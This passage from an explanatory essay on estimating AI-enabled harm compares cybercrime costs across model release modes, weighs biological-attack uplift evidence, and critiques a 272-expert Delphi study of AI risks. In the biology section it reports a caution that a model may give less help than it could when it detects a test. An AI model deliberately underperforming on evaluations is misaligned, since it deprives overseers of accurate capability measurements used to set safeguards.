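The amount of harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from public access by an assumed factor for each way of releasing the model. The factor is 2 for open weights, which anyone can copy and modify, and about 0.6 for a public model with safety filters. With trusted access, only customers who pass identity checks can use the model.

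| Release | If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Trusted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

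Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure from public access for the central estimate to fall below $1 billion. Trusted access falls below $1 billion in every column, but only because of the assumed factors, which nobody has tested against real identity checks or attempts to evade them.

The order of the rows is more reliable than the figures in them. Each step down the table reduces the assumed exposure for every type of attacker, from petty criminals to states, so the exceedance curves never cross and no cutoff can reverse the ranking. The ranking does not account for the drawbacks of each restriction. Fewer people can use a restricted model to find and fix security flaws, and the calculation gives that work no value.

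Identity checks also change the mix of attacks. They are assumed to remove 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled attackers but only 91% of the exposure to states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The four cheapest kinds of attack cause 73% of the added harm under public access and 45% under trusted access. A company that has introduced strict vetting should therefore give larger attacks more relative weight than before.

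### Biological attacks: a formula without numbers

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but give no total, because the evidence is too limited to estimate any of the formula's three terms. Sophisticated attacks are so rare in modern times that their yearly number is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical.

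The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of completing each one. Several stages need materials or hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily supply. The paper argues that help with planning may therefore change little while the later stages remain hard, but warns that laboratory automation and biological design tools are making those stages easier.

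This argument needs care, because doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, however hard the other stages are. Suppose an attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. A model that doubles the chance of getting through the planning stage adds ten expected deaths per attempt, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail. The argument is stronger if planning was already easy, since a stage with a 90% chance of success has little room for improvement.

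Difficult stages are also less of an obstacle if attackers have several ways past them. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

Experiments have measured parts of this process. A 2024 RAND study found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with the language models of the time and those made with the internet alone. In Anthropic's later trials, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on written protocols by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the twofold increase that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues caution that the trials were small and that a model may give less help than it could when it detects a test.

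Even if trials reliably showed that the chance of success doubled, we couldn't calculate expected harm without the missing baseline, the annual chance of an attack. Doubling a chance of one in a thousand adds a thousand times as much risk as doubling a chance of one in a million. Estimating the baseline therefore matters more than making the trials more precise.

For AI systems that automate AI research, the paper does not estimate harm because there is no comparable precedent. It instead proposes a limit on the speed of progress, which a company would reach if AI progressed at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months. It estimates that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the trend.

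### 272 experts and five levels of harm

Where there are no records, researchers can ask experts for probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own ratings.

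The experts considered 24 risks, but each rated severity only for those within their own expertise, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organizations carry on as before, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

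| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

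Without extra measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures are easy to misread because the top level equates a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The American state laws imply $20 million per casualty. At the US government's value of $14.2 million per life, a million deaths would be a loss of $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial minimum for the same level. The scale also covers eight other kinds of harm, such as damage to privacy and democracy, so an expert who gave a risk a 15% chance of catastrophe may not have been thinking about deaths.

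It is also unclear whether experts should have added up small harms. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, reproduces the question, which asks how likely each level of harm is over the five years and contains no single-incident rule. At $67.9 billion a year, AI-enabled cybercrime would pass $100 billion in 18 months. An expert who added up the attacks would call this catastrophic, while one who looked for a single enormous attack might call it severe or less. (A loss of $50 billion has no level. The gap appeared when the researchers raised the financial minimum for the top level from $10 billion after a pilot test.)

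The 18 separate figures also don't give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. But many of the risks overlap, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way.

### Which risks change places

Saeri and colleagues report both the chance of catastrophe and the mean severity across all five levels. The table ranks eight risks by chance of catastrophe. The starting figure for misalignment (AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones) is the sum of the 9% that remained and the reported eight-point reduction. The starting figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

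| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 3.44 or less | 17% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
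| Failure of governance | 3.44 or less | about 14% | 5% to 10% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Competition ties for first by mean severity but ranks behind at least three others when only the top severity level counts. False information falls from fifth to eighth or lower. Experts apparently expect it to do a good deal of harm but not to reach the top level often, so a planner who looked only at catastrophes would give it lower priority.

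However, the evidence for these changes is weak. The 95% interval is 8.9% to 18.1% for false information and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, so even the intervals in the first and last rows overlap slightly. The mean severities differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

Mean severity is also a poor substitute for expected harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that mean severity is the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, as does one with an equal chance of negligible and catastrophic harm. If the harm is measured in deaths, the first would kill at most 99 people and the second at least 500,000 on average.

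Replacing the level numbers with deaths or dollars would help, but the top level has no upper limit. Suppose two risks each have a 20% chance of reaching that level. When they do, the first always costs $100 billion, while the second kills 100 million people one time in ten. The two could have the same mean severity score and the same chance of catastrophe, although the second is far worse. Britain's capped impact scores had a similar fault.

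The difference between the two futures is more useful for choosing mitigations than either ranking. Experts estimated that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for competition and about five for environmental harm, from almost the same starting point. The largest risk is therefore not necessarily the best place to spend money. But these estimates aren't enough to choose which measure to fund, because the experts assumed action on every risk at once and did not estimate costs.

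### Forecasts that measure one cutoff

Several other forecasts cover only a single level of harm. One on the forecasting site Metaculus is about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, a pairing that implies $200 million per death. Forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues cite used a much higher threshold, 800 million deaths, and produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% for the chance of reaching it by 2030.

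Forecasts with different cutoffs could in principle be points on one exceedance curve. If a 21.5% chance of a million deaths and a 0.35% chance of 800 million were on the same power-law curve, its exponent would be about 0.6. If the chance of 800 million deaths were 0.01% instead, the exponent would be about 1.15. As the first section showed, a power law has no finite average when the exponent is 1 or below, so it is unclear from these forecasts whether expected deaths depend mainly on the largest conceivable disaster. The comparison is crude because the 21.5% also includes financial and other harms, and because different people made the forecasts.

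The estimates also depend on who makes them. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows a tenfold difference. They also note that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Experts know more about the technology, but those who volunteer to assess its dangers may be unusually worried about them.

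### Fraud or mass killing?

Suppose a company can afford one of two safeguards for a public model. The first prevents 5% of the harm the model adds through the four least costly kinds of cyberattack, which saves about $2.5 billion a year on the central estimate. The second halves the extra chance that somebody uses the model to kill a million people.

At $14.2 million per life, the second safeguard is better if the model would otherwise add at least one such attack every 2,900 years or so. Nobody knows whether it would. The experts' 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks works out to about 4.6% a year. If only one in a hundred of those catastrophes killed a million people, there would be one that deadly about every 2,200 years across all AI models combined. For someone who thinks a single model would add one such attack every 10,000 years, the fraud safeguard is the better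 choice.

The fraud estimate is uncertain too. The two safeguards are equally good at a rate of one attack in about 1,400 years if cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year, or one in about 14,000 years if it costs $100 billion.

With a cutoff of 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident, only the safeguard against mass killing gets any credit. Counting total losses over five years doesn't help the fraud safeguard much, because fraud and other cheap attacks would add about $248 billion in that time. A 5% cut would leave $236 billion, still above the Delphi study's $100 billion minimum for catastrophe.

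Some safeguards work against both dangers. Vetting customers keeps out many fraudsters and some would-be poisoners, and protecting a model's weights from theft stops attackers from removing its other safeguards. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that because one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, protections built into the model or system can reduce many risks together. Other safeguards, such as spam filters and classifiers for dangerous biology, are much more specialized.

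A shared safeguard can be the best choice even if it is less effective against each danger than a specialized one. Suppose vetting costs the same as the other two options, prevents 3% of fraud and removes a third of the extra chance of mass killing. On the central fraud estimate, vetting is the best of the three if the model would add one mass killing every 1,600 to 4,800 years. The fraud safeguard is best if mass killings would be rarer than that, and the biological safeguard is best if they would be more common. Vetting is therefore attractive to someone who can't say whether the interval is longer or shorter than 2,900 years, the point at which the two specialized safeguards are equally good.

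### Could these estimates replace a cutoff?

A useful test is to change the uncertain inputs and see whether the ranking of mitigations stays the same. The ranking of the five ways of releasing a model does. For example, trusted access causes less AI-enabled crime than open weights whether cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion. Someone still has to decide whether the reduction in crime is worth the lost uses.

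Comparisons between kinds of cyberattack are less reliable. In the paper's figures, the model adds about 5,000 times as much harm through the four cheapest kinds as through attacks on infrastructure and whole nations, largely because the paper assumes that the model barely helps the most skilled attackers. If existing attackers in the four cheapest kinds gained the newcomers' success rates, and the success rate of attacks on infrastructure and whole nations rose from 10% to 12%, the ratio would fall to about 19. Fraud would still account for much more of the harm, but a cheap safeguard for power grids could easily prevent more harm per dollar than an expensive one against phishing.

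Plausible frequency estimates can put either fraud or mass killing first, so they don't settle which should take priority. The Delphi study doesn't settle it either, because its 21% chance of "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, a bad run of cybercrime or the loss of privacy worldwide. To produce an exceedance curve, the experts would have to give separate probabilities for several death tolls and several amounts of financial loss.

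These estimates are therefore good enough to help rank some cyber safeguards, but not to divide a budget between cyber and biological ones. A severity cutoff doesn't remove this difficulty. A company applying a 50-death cutoff to a new model still has to judge how much more likely the model makes a biological attack that kills more than 50 people, and it has hardly more evidence about that than about an attack that kills a million.
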